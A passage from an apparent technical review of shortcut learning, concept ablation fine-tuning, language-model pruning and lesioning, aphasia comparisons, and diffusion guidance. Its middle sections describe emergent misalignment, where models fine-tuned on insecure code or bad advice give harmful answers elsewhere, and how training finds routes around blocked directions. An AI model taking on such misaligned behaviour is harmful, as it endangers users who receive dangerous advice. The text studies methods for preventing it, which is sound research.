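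*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes this effect, known as gradient starvation, as one predictive feature inhibiting the learning of another. Larger networks show a similar bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks of several designs relied only on the simplest feature when all the features predicted the label equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks relied more on simple cues such as colour than on complex ones such as orientation, and suggests that many more weight settings produce simple solutions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, an easy but misleading cue competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it.

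More data can help if the easy cue, such as colour, sometimes fails. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the cost of its errors. If colour were wrong in one image in 100, a million images would contain 10,000 exceptions, enough to justify a more complex rule. But if colour never fails in the training data, more of the same data will not reveal the problem.

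### Muting the strongest features

Representation self-challenging, an early method for image networks, blocks the easiest cues without identifying them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, compare ordinary training to a child who learns from a picture book that cats have chubby faces and then stops looking for other differences. Their method repeats three steps:

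1. Measure how strongly the correct label's score responds to each feature near the end of the network.
2. Set the third of the features with the strongest response to zero.
3. Predict the label from the remaining features and update the whole network.

The researchers applied this to a random third of the images in each batch. They evaluated it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained the network on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth.

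| Features muted | Average accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.94% | 70.59% |
| Random | 81.22% | 74.39% |
| Most active | 82.91% | 76.65% |
| Strongest effect on the correct label | 85.15% | 80.85% |

Sketches have no colour, so the large gain on them suggests that the networks had learned to use other cues. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Huang and colleagues chose their settings by comparing results on PACS, so the best score may be slightly too high, though they also tuned the alternatives.

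Like Excitation Dropout, the method cannot distinguish unwanted features from useful ones. In a simpler version, muting two thirds of the features instead of one third lowered average accuracy from 83.95 to 81.97 percent.

### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method, CAFT for short, that blocks only concepts the researchers have identified as unwanted. They applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with security flaws may start giving dangerous personal advice. CAFT has four steps:

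1. **Find candidate directions.** One option is principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which activations differ before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once.
2. **Judge them.** Researchers read the texts that produce extreme values along each direction, and select the directions that seem to stand for the unwanted concept. Some of those selected for insecure code responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.
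3. **Fine-tune with the block.** Starting again from the original model, they project the selected directions out of the activations, which also removes them from the gradients in the backward pass.
4. **Lift the block.** The finished model runs normally, without the projection.

The first two steps use the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to general prompts, so the researchers do not need examples from situations where the model might misbehave.

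CAFT with principal component analysis reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* gives a tenfold reduction, with no loss of performance on the kind of data used for training. The models could still write insecure code, but they were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that had the same level of insecure code, so CAFT did more than limit learning. Directions chosen by people worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

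In the other two tasks, every training example contained a misleading cue that was reversed in the test. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, while ignoring a link between gender and profession. In the other, it received two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn to ignore one. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of questions. CAFT raised accuracy from near zero to near 100 percent in some cases. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal component analysis on these tasks, but worse against misalignment.

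In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested a similar block on the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B. While training the model on insecure code, they projected out a single direction taken from the activations behind misaligned answers. After they lifted the block, 1.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.75 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.4 percent after blocking a random direction. Two more training runs also showed a reduction.

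Drake and Eberstadt also found evidence that the unwanted direction was an easy route. At the start of training, moving the activations along it lowered the loss on insecure code, while moving them along a random direction had almost no effect. These models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, misalignment averaged 0.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for LoRA over the same set of runs. They suggest that a model with more adjustable weights can learn a separate solution for insecure code without using the shortcut.

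Misalignment rates are hard to compare between studies. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the results of misaligning and realigning models depended heavily on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. A comparison with a model trained on the same data while a random direction is blocked, as in Drake and Eberstadt's work, is therefore better evidence than a low rate by itself.

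### Why the effect can outlast the block

The colour weight in the earlier example started at zero, but a large language model already contains the unwanted concept before fine-tuning. Blocking the concept can stop fine-tuning from strengthening it.

Suppose a model's activations have a value of 1 along an unwanted direction, and the training data is easiest to fit if later layers receive a value of 5. During training, researchers can project the direction out, or add or subtract a fixed amount along it.

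| During fine-tuning | Value later layers receive at first | Change that training favours | Model's own value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Project the direction out | 0 | None | About 1 |
| Add 4 | 5 | None | About 1 |
| Subtract 4 | −3 | +8 | 9 |

With projection, later layers receive zero whatever value the model computes, so changing that value cannot lower the loss. Training has to fit the data another way, and once it has, little error remains to push the model back towards the unwanted route.

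The CAFT team later tested the method's effects on activations and gradients separately. In one of their two models, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, changing only the activations had no effect, but blocking only the gradients gave most of the benefit. Part of the difference might come from the models' original values along the direction. If a value is −2, setting it to zero has the same immediate effect as adding 2, so projection can sometimes work like the method in the third row of the table.

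### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used it while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. A model trained on such facts can learn them one by one or become generally more willing to state things it does not know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 percent, but also made the model invent more false information.

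Chen and Arditi added a "hallucination" direction during training, a method called preventative steering. This brought the model's rate of invention back to its original level, and accuracy on the new facts was 79 percent, 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. When they instead subtracted the direction from an ordinarily fine-tuned model as it answered, accuracy fell much further, to 37 percent, for the same reduction in invention. Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

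*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either flattery or hallucination. At the highest strength, preventative steering left hallucination scores at 70 percent or more in every model. They added the direction at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at all layers, which may explain some of the difference in results. The data also differed.

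Steering against hallucination also reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points on one standard test, while MMLU scores barely changed. The training data had probably made the models more compliant, and steering may have counteracted that. This side effect was welcome here, but it would not have shown up in tests of knowledge and hallucination.

Subtracting the direction during training can backfire, as expected from the last row of the table. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it while training all the weights of two models on openly bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent in the seven-billion-weight model and from 19.2 to 28.4 percent in the 32-billion-weight model. Subtracting random directions did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction is not a general remedy, but in this experiment they used subtraction,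 which can have the opposite effect to projection.

### Finding the concept

CAFT works only if researchers know which concept to block and can find it. It failed on one pair of questions, about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the team could not separate two closely related grammatical concepts. Judging directions by hand takes a lot of work, and automated judging was less effective.

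Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, object that this work has to be repeated for each model, and that nobody has tested CAFT across the range of models they studied. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early, which requires no access to a model's internals. Early stopping does not help if the model learns the unwanted solution before the wanted one, but it can be combined with CAFT.

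Other methods take less work. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found directions in Qwen2.5-14B's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers, preceded by prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and derived the directions from the differences in activations. Researchers must still guess in advance which trait will cause problems.

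### Losing the trained skill

Nadaf's block was the most effective of these against misalignment, but it also did the most damage to the trained behaviour. Projecting out the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 percent. The model was supposed to learn to give bad advice on one subject, and its score for that fell from 0.902 to zero.

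The block may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless character. This is hard to judge because Nadaf scored the trained and unwanted behaviours on the same alignment scale, and anything that made all answers safer would reduce both. Insecure code is a cleaner test because researchers can score the code separately from the answers to general questions. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, 8.0 percent of the code was insecure after they blocked the unwanted direction, compared with 10.4 percent after they blocked a random one, so most of the trained behaviour survived.

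Nadaf also applied the projection to a model that had finished ordinary fine-tuning. This removed only 36 percent of the misalignment, so blocking the directions during training was much more effective than blocking them afterwards.

### Routes around the block

The network may also learn the unwanted solution through directions that the researchers did not block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed this in Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 20 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. Instead of projecting them out, they added a penalty to the training loss:

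total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of the summed squared excesses

A feature's excess is how far it has moved in the unwanted direction from its value in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature linked to misalignment rises from 2 to 5, its excess is 3 and its squared excess is 9. If it falls to 1 instead, its excess is zero.

One setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 percent and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4 percent relative to ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over six kinds of training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The penalty balanced safety and skill better than preventative steering did, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with CAFT.

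These results came from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 did not prevent this, so the return did not require changes to those layers. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's as each token was generated, misalignment disappeared. The signal causing misalignment must therefore have passed through layer 20 outside the blocked features.

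A new search at that layer found more features that could influence misalignment. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower during longer training. This is good evidence that training had built or strengthened another route around the block.

Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return during a second pass with full projection, but the model had also lost the behaviour it was supposed to learn. Blocking one layer may not be enough for other kinds of shortcut either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of the vision models it examined was responsible for shortcuts. Earlier layers mostly helped encode the misleading cue, while later ones were mostly responsible for forgetting the useful one.

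## What damaged language models lose

Blocking one concept is meant to leave a model's other abilities intact. Cruder damage, such as removing whole layers, affects many abilities, but not equally. Long chains of reasoning usually fail first, followed soon by exact skills such as arithmetic and coding, while summaries and multiple-choice scores decline last. Damage to smaller parts can make the model repeat itself, write vague sentences and drift off the subject.

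### Removing whole layers

In 2024 several teams, including Andrey Gromov and colleagues in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found that language models could do without many of their deeper layers. According to Shrestha and colleagues' summary of these findings, models kept more than 80 percent of their original accuracy on multiple-choice tests after losing 20 to 25 percent of their layers.

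ShortGPT compares the residual stream before and after each layer and removes the layers that change its direction least. The comparison typically uses ordinary web text. A layer that changes the direction little on that text may still be essential for the few tokens where the model has to add numbers correctly.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, used ShortGPT to remove layers from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slowly as they removed more layers. But its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems that can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

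The effect of removing just one layer is less clear. Wang, Lyu and colleagues say in their introduction that performance on AIME24 collapsed after they removed one layer. But in their more detailed tests, the model with one layer missing still did better when it could use more tokens to reason, and on graduate-level science questions it came close to the intact model or slightly passed it. With two or three layers missing, accuracy dropped sharply, and it levelled off as the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Letting the model try each AIME24 problem up to 32 times helped a little, but it still did much worse than the intact model.

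Factual knowledge seems to survive pruning better than reasoning does, but the evidence comes from MMLU, where the model only has to recognise the right answer. Neither team tested whether a pruned model can still recall facts in its own words.

### Why multiple-choice tests hide the loss

In many multiple-choice tests, researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and count the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. In an invented example, an intact model gives the right option a probability of 70 percent and the most probable wrong option 12 percent. After damage, it gives them 3 percent and 2 percent, and gives the word "the" 40 percent. The damaged model still gets the question right, but its most probable next word is "the". This may be how a model without its super weights could still answer most four-choice science questions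 correctly.

Lucky guesses hide some of the loss too. A model that knows nothing would still score about 25 percent on a four-choice test. If damage lowers a model's score from 70 to 56 percent, the model keeps 80 percent of its accuracy. But if it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows falls from 60 to 41 percent, so it keeps only 69 percent of its knowledge.

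The length of the answer makes an even bigger difference, because a long solution needs many correct steps in a row, while a multiple-choice question needs only one correct comparison. The table shows the chance of getting every step right if errors are independent and the model never corrects them.

| Chance that a single step is right | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|
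| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

A drop in accuracy per step from 99.99 to 99 percent would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it would make a correct solution of 1,000 steps almost impossible.

Reasoning models sometimes catch their own mistakes, so an undamaged one should do better than the table suggests. Damage also weakens this ability. Wang, Lyu and colleagues used a separate language model to count how often s1.1-7B, a second reasoning model, checked its work or went back to revise a step when answering AIME24 problems. Removing one layer with ShortGPT lowered the average number of checks from 2.17 to 0.87 and the average number of revisions from 2.07 to 0.73.

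### Wrong sums and endless loops

Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models of seven to eight billion weights to see which skills failed. Removing some layers made almost no difference, while removing others caused sharp drops in school mathematics or coding. The depth of the critical layers varied between models, and often between the two tasks. News summaries stayed largely stable unless removing a layer disrupted the model's writing in general.

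Repetitive text accounted for only some of these failures. Removing certain layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B badly damaged their performance in mathematics and coding but left their writing mostly intact. Removing layer 24 from Mistral-7B largely preserved its scores, but the model produced rambling text after it had given a valid answer.

Many wrong solutions contained simple arithmetic errors. In a problem about a man with 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day, the pruned model set up the calculation correctly but wrote "32 × 6 = 364" instead of 192. It then made another error when multiplying 364 by seven. In Llama, the layers whose removal damaged basic arithmetic were largely the same ones whose removal lowered its score on word problems, which suggests that bad arithmetic caused many of the wrong answers.

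Code is similarly fragile, because a single missing bracket can stop a program from running. Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B caused a sharp rise in unbalanced brackets. Even after retraining, models missing a quarter of their layers produced code with unclosed brackets and undefined variables.

Long reasoning often ended in a loop. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least ten times. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that looped after three kinds of pruning. LaCo, the method in the last column, merges neighbouring layers instead of deleting them.

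| Layers removed | ShortGPT | Deepest layers first | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 40% | 53% | 3% |
| Two | 100% | 87% | 10% |

Merging layers hardly increased looping in this model but still severely damaged its long reasoning, so a model that doesn't loop may be just as damaged as one that does.

Retraining on worked solutions reduced looping to 3 percent of answers or less, but accuracy stayed well below the intact model's. One problem required finding a certain prime number, 17. Before retraining, s1.1-7B with one layer missing found 17 and then repeated the same statement about it over and over. After retraining, its failure was less obvious. It settled on 11 and wrote what looked like a finished solution, with a final answer of 5 instead of 110.

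Penalizing repetition during generation did not help either. When Qwen3-8B was missing one layer, a strong penalty on repeated tokens lowered its accuracy on AIME24 from 47.8 to 12.2 percent. One likely reason is that solving math problems requires repeating numbers and symbols.

### Free text after damage to one matrix

Roll and colleagues used much smaller lesions, damaging one weight matrix in one layer at a time. They worked with five models of about one billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Four of the seven kinds of matrix they damaged belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The other three belong to the feed-forward network, where the gate and up matrices set the neurons' activations and the down matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

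The researchers set 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a matrix's weights to zero. They then gave the model 20 short prompts, such as describing a scene, repeating a word or answering a simple question. This produced 112,426 outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery. The battery is based on a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

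At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8 percent after attention damage. Roll and colleagues concluded that feed-forward damage makes text vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift from the prompt, while attention damage does more harm to fluency and the forms of words.

When the researchers zeroed an entire up matrix in Gemma and asked it to describe a boy pushing a girl, it wrote "The girl is the girl. She has a thing." These sentences are grammatical but contain almost no information. When the researchers instead zeroed an entire key matrix, the model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

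The average differences between feed-forward and attention damage were small. The table compares lesions of the same strength in the same layer of the same model. A positive number means the symptom was more common after feed-forward damage.

| Symptom | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 2.72 | 1.55 to 3.95 |
| Off topic | 1.36 | 0.10 to 2.69 |
| Stock phrases | 1.05 | 0.07 to 2.06 |
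| False starts | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.45 |
| Loops | 0.86 | −0.39 to 2.08 |

After a correction for testing 21 symptoms, only the differences in unclear meaning and false starts were reliable. The result for meaning fits the researchers' account. But false starts are a fluency problem, and they were more common after feed-forward damage, so the claim that attention damage harms fluency more has weaker support.

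The scoring adds uncertainty, because a second language model also found a difference between the two kinds of damage, but in different symptoms. Given a lesion's symptoms, a statistical classifier correctly identified which kind of matrix the researchers had damaged about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The evidence supports a small average difference, but it is too weak to diagnose the damage from the text.

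Some symptoms had little to do with the damage. In longer answers, the rate of loops, stock phrases and drift averaged 33.4 percent in damaged models and 32.3 percent in intact ones. The models always wrote the most probable token, which encourages loops in small models. Loops disappeared from the output of a Gemma model with damaged gate matrices when the researchers added some randomness and a penalty on repetition. Drift depended less on these settings. It was more common after damage to gate matrices than to key matrices in 24 of the 25 settings the researchers tried.

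Depth had a clearer effect than the type of matrix. Damage to early layers did the most harm overall, and damage to roughly the last 30 percent caused almost no symptoms. Missing grammatical words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems of meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Malformed words and false starts peaked about 60 percent of the way through. But symptoms of grammar and word form were rare, averaging 1.1 and 0.2 percent, so their peaks depend on relatively few outputs.

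### Instruction tuning and model size

Two of the five models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other three had also been trained to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning. Roll and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the number of symptoms by 81 percent, though the remaining symptoms occurred in similar proportions. Some of this difference probably existed before the damage, because small base models often loop even when intact. The 81 percent therefore doesn't measure how much instruction tuning protects a model from damage.

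A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, needed more damage before symptoms appeared. Damaging one matrix in one layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damaging two components had little effect. Zeroing 25 percent of the gate weights in several layers at once produced loops at a rate of 0.41, compared with 0.02 for the same damage to key matrices.

Size may not be the only reason for this resistance. Qwen2.5-7B comes from a different family than the Llama and OLMo models and has 28 layers to their 16, so each layer is a smaller share of the network. Its test was also small, with only 12 kinds of damage. A single lesion can still do serious harm in a model with more than one billion weights. In a three-billion-weight Qwen model, zeroing 75 percent of the gate weights in one early layer lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 52.5 points. Size also doesn't protect a model when the damage hits a few critical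 neurons, as in the 72-billion-weight model that collapsed after losing three.

A model can be harmed without showing language symptoms. Shrestha and colleagues, who also tested Qwen2.5-7B, found that removing a single layer could severely damage its mathematics or coding while its text stayed readable. Removing a whole layer does more damage than Roll and colleagues did, but none of their prompts would have tested mathematics or coding.

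### The dispute over aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases with missing grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Researchers disagree about whether damaged language models fail in similar ways.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that damaging parts of a language model can produce deficits resembling clinical types of aphasia. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with each type of aphasia and identified the components that contributed most to that training. They then damaged up to 2 percent of those components in the original models. The models were OLMoE, which was also used in the retraining experiment on grammar and meaning, and the related OLMo, which has no experts.

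Scores on a text version of a clinical test fell steadily as the damage increased, and fell less when the researchers damaged random components. This is good evidence that the chosen components mattered for language, but weaker evidence that damaging them produced two distinct disorders. The test combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score out of 100, which measures severity more than type. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the normal cutoff of 93.8, so even a slight decline would put them in the range for aphasia. The evidence for different types comes mainly from sample answers. For example, OLMoE with damage linked to Broca's aphasia answered "How are you today?" with "Yes", which is too short to support any diagnosis.

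Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared individual patients with damaged versions of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name objects in pictures. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, then sorted the model's answers into seven categories, such as correct names, words with a related meaning, invented words and no response. For 97.8 percent of the 278 patients, they found a version of the damaged model that matched the patient in at least six categories.

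That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each match was the best of 200,000 attempts (4,000 combinations of layer and noise, each with 50 random draws). In a fairer comparison, the researchers drew only five combinations per patient, and 34.9 percent of patients had a match in at least six categories. When they drew the number of answers in each category independently, which removes any link between types of error, the figure was 25.8 percent. The model's errors therefore tend to occur together as patients' errors do, but the effect is modest.

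The model also rarely made one common type of error, answering with a real word that sounds like the right one. Such words made up at most 8.4 percent of its answers when the researchers perturbed half of the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of about 38 percent in patients who mainly make this error. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the model does not group words by sound when it stores them.

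Roll and colleagues compared their damaged models with 6,000 samples of speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also clustered differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set that human experts had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did. The models' high rate of loops depends partly on how they choose tokens, so it is weak evidence about the effects of damage. Their low rates of word-finding trouble and empty speech are stronger evidence of a real difference.

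*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) helps explain why the earlier studies disagree. The researchers trained a classifier to tell apart the types of aphasia, healthy speech and "model scrambles", which are failures such as stray symbols that people do not produce. They then removed attention heads until the classifier put a model's answer in a chosen aphasia category. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the damaged models' answers. A deliberate search can therefore find damage that makes a model's answers resemble aphasia.

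The resemblance didn't carry over from that one prompt to others. When the researchers gave models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like lesions other topics, only one of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic. The lesions still did general damage, as the models got a median of four out of 15 short language questions right, compared with 8.5 when intact.

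The researchers also tried to undo the lesions. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts, then projected that direction out of the residual stream after every layer. This moved the answer out of the aphasia category in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those answers were scrambles rather than normal speech. Projecting out a random direction did the same in 50 or 51 cases. Restoring one of the removed heads also usually moved the answer out of the aphasia category, but 80 percent of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13 percent were normal.

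Almost any disturbance destroyed the resemblance to patients' speech without restoring normal language. If the lesion had removed a distinct language function, partial repair should have brought the answer closer to normal speech. The result favours the view of Roll and colleagues that damaged models can share symptoms with patients without having the same disorder.

### Steady averages and sudden failures

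In the picture-naming experiment, correct answers fell gradually from 96.5 percent under the mildest noise to 0.6 percent under the strongest, averaged over every layer and many random draws. Such an average can fall gradually even when individual answers fail suddenly. The decline was faster when the noise affected early layers, and more abrupt when it affected 80 percent of a layer rather than 50 percent.

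If a model always writes its most probable token, damage doesn't change the output until another token becomes more probable than the right one. Different answers fail at different levels of damage, so the average score over many questions declines smoothly. A long calculation may fail as soon as one token changes, which helps explain why Qwen3-8B could tolerate the loss of one layer in some tests but not two.

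Someone using a damaged model might therefore notice nothing wrong for some time. A wrong sum in a well-written solution is harder to spot than loops or drift, and retraining can remove the loops without repairing the reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues recommend testing a pruned model on the tasks it will actually perform, because it can look almost intact on standard multiple-choice tests.

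## Cases in which damage improves output

Damaging a network usually makes its output worse, but it could lead to better output in two ways. The damaged network might score higher than the intact one, or it might score lower and still be useful because the difference between their outputs can indicate which errors to correct. Image generators provide good evidence that a worse copy is useful for this comparison. Most reports of damaged networks outperforming intact ones have a narrower explanation.

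### Pushing away from a worse prediction

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in a few dozen steps. At each step the network predicts the finished image, and the image moves part of the way towards that prediction. Guidance uses two predictions, a better one and a worse one, and exaggerates the difference between them:

result = w × good + (1 − w) × bad

With w = 1, the result is the good prediction. Suppose the good prediction for a pixel's brightness is 1.0 and the bad one is 0.7. With w = 2, the result is 2 × 1.0 − 0.7 = 1.3, which is further from the bad prediction than the good one is.

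The standard method, classifier-free guidance, gets the worse prediction by running the model without its prompt. This makes the images clearer and closer to the prompt, but less varied. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argued that the images become clearer because the model is worse without a prompt, when it has to cover every kind of image. They therefore kept the prompt and took the worse prediction from a smaller version of the model that had a sixteenth of the training.

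The table shows the results for a model that generates photographs in 1,000 categories. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so a lower score is better.

| Source of the worse prediction | FID |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 |
| Same model without a prompt | 2.23 |
| Smaller model | 2.13 |
| Less trained model of the same size | 1.51 |
| Smaller and less trained model | 1.34 |

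The method also works for models that take no prompt, which cannot use classifier-free guidance. It lowered their FID from 11.67 to 3.86. Training the weaker model added only 3.6 percent to the training compute.

### Why the errors have to match

Suppose the correct brightness in the earlier example is 1.3, so the good prediction is 0.3 too low. With w = 2, the result depends on the error in the bad prediction:

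| Bad prediction | Its error | Result | Error of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 1.6 | +0.3 | 0.4 | −0.9 |

Guidance can remove an error if the bad copy has the same error but larger. It changes nothing if both copies give the same output, and makes the error worse if the bad copy errs in the opposite direction. If the bad copy's error is k times as large as the good copy's, the errors cancel when the guidance weight w = k / (k − 1). In practice k varies across the image and between steps, so no single w cancels the error everywhere, and too large a value overcorrects.

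A weaker version of the same model is likely to make the same mistakes because of how both are trained. The training loss penalises a diffusion model heavily for treating any real image as very improbable, so the model also gives some probability to odd or broken images. A smaller, less trained model gives more probability to the same kinds of images. Moving away from the weaker model's prediction therefore tends to move the image towards probable images.

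Karras and colleagues damaged copies of a trained model to test whether guidance requires both copies to have the same kind of errors. Dropout of 5 percent raised the model's FID (lower is better) from 2.56 to 4.98, and dropout of 10 percent raised it to 15.00. Using the 10 percent copy to guide the 5 percent copy lowered FID to 2.55, undoing the damage. Guidance also undid the damage when both copies had extra noise in their input. It gave no improvement when one copy had dropout and the other had input noise.

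The same researchers also tried to guide the undamaged model with an artificially damaged copy, which "did not work at all". A copy with dropout makes errors that the intact model does not make, even in a milder form. This experiment counts against the idea that any damaged copy can guide a model.

### Dropping random blocks

A later method did get useful guidance from a damaged copy of an intact model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models*, skipped a few randomly chosen blocks of a transformer, with a new choice at every step. They added the resulting correction to classifier-free guidance:

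result = ordinary guided prediction + ω × (full prediction − prediction with blocks missing)

Here ω sets the strength of the correction. Small values improved a score for visual appeal, and larger ones lowered it. Averaging over several random choices at each step was little better than using one.

Chen and colleagues reasoned that neighbouring blocks produce similar outputs, so a network missing one or two makes nearly the same prediction with more pronounced errors. This may explain why the method worked when the artificial damage in the 2024 experiments did not. Skipping a block reduces the network's capacity, and intact models are also weakened by limited capacity. But neither team compared the two kinds of damage directly, and the 2024 team did not combine its damaged copies with classifier-free guidance.

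The amount of damage matters. The table gives the visual appeal scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has 24 blocks.

| Blocks skipped | Share of the network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.618 |
| 1 | 4% | 4.652 |
| 2 | 8% | 4.643 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.616 |
| 4 | 17% | 4.531 |

Chen and colleagues recommend skipping about 10 percent of the blocks, but in this test the gain had already disappeared at three blocks. Skipping the first block made the images worse in both designs they examined. Elhoushi and colleagues likewise found that the best layer dropout never skips the first layer. No simple rule predicted which other block was best to skip, and choosing at random did better than most fixed choices.

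Skipping blocks improves output, but mostly by a small amount. On photographs in 1,000 categories, a model without guidance had an FID of 9.41. Classifier-free guidance lowered it to 2.15, and skipping blocks lowered it further to 2.03 (or 2.08, since the paper gives both figures). The gains were larger when prompts described several objects with particular colours and shapes, with the score for correct colours rising from 51.29 to 57.57 percent. For video, the total score of a small model rose from 80.29 to 80.93, and that of a larger one from 82.65 to 82.84.

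The extra prediction at each step increases computing time by about 40 percent, from 29.2 to 40.2 seconds in one test, but needs no additional memory. Chen and colleagues compared their method with using the extra time for more ordinary steps. Twenty steps with their method, which took as much computing time as 28 ordinary ones, scored higher for human preference than 60 ordinary steps.

A mildly damaged copy may work better than a badly damaged one because its prediction has more in common with the intact network's. Han, Zhang and Wang (2026) make this argument for prompts in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions*. They left the network intact and removed the main content words from the prompt, but kept the tokens that hold its general context. Subtracting the resulting "almost good" prediction from the full-prompt prediction cancels what the two share and leaves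 mainly the missing content. With an empty prompt, the predictions differ in many ways, and the correction interferes more with the removal of noise. Their method also shows that guidance needs a worse prediction, which can come from an undamaged network.

### Contrasting a language model with a damaged copy

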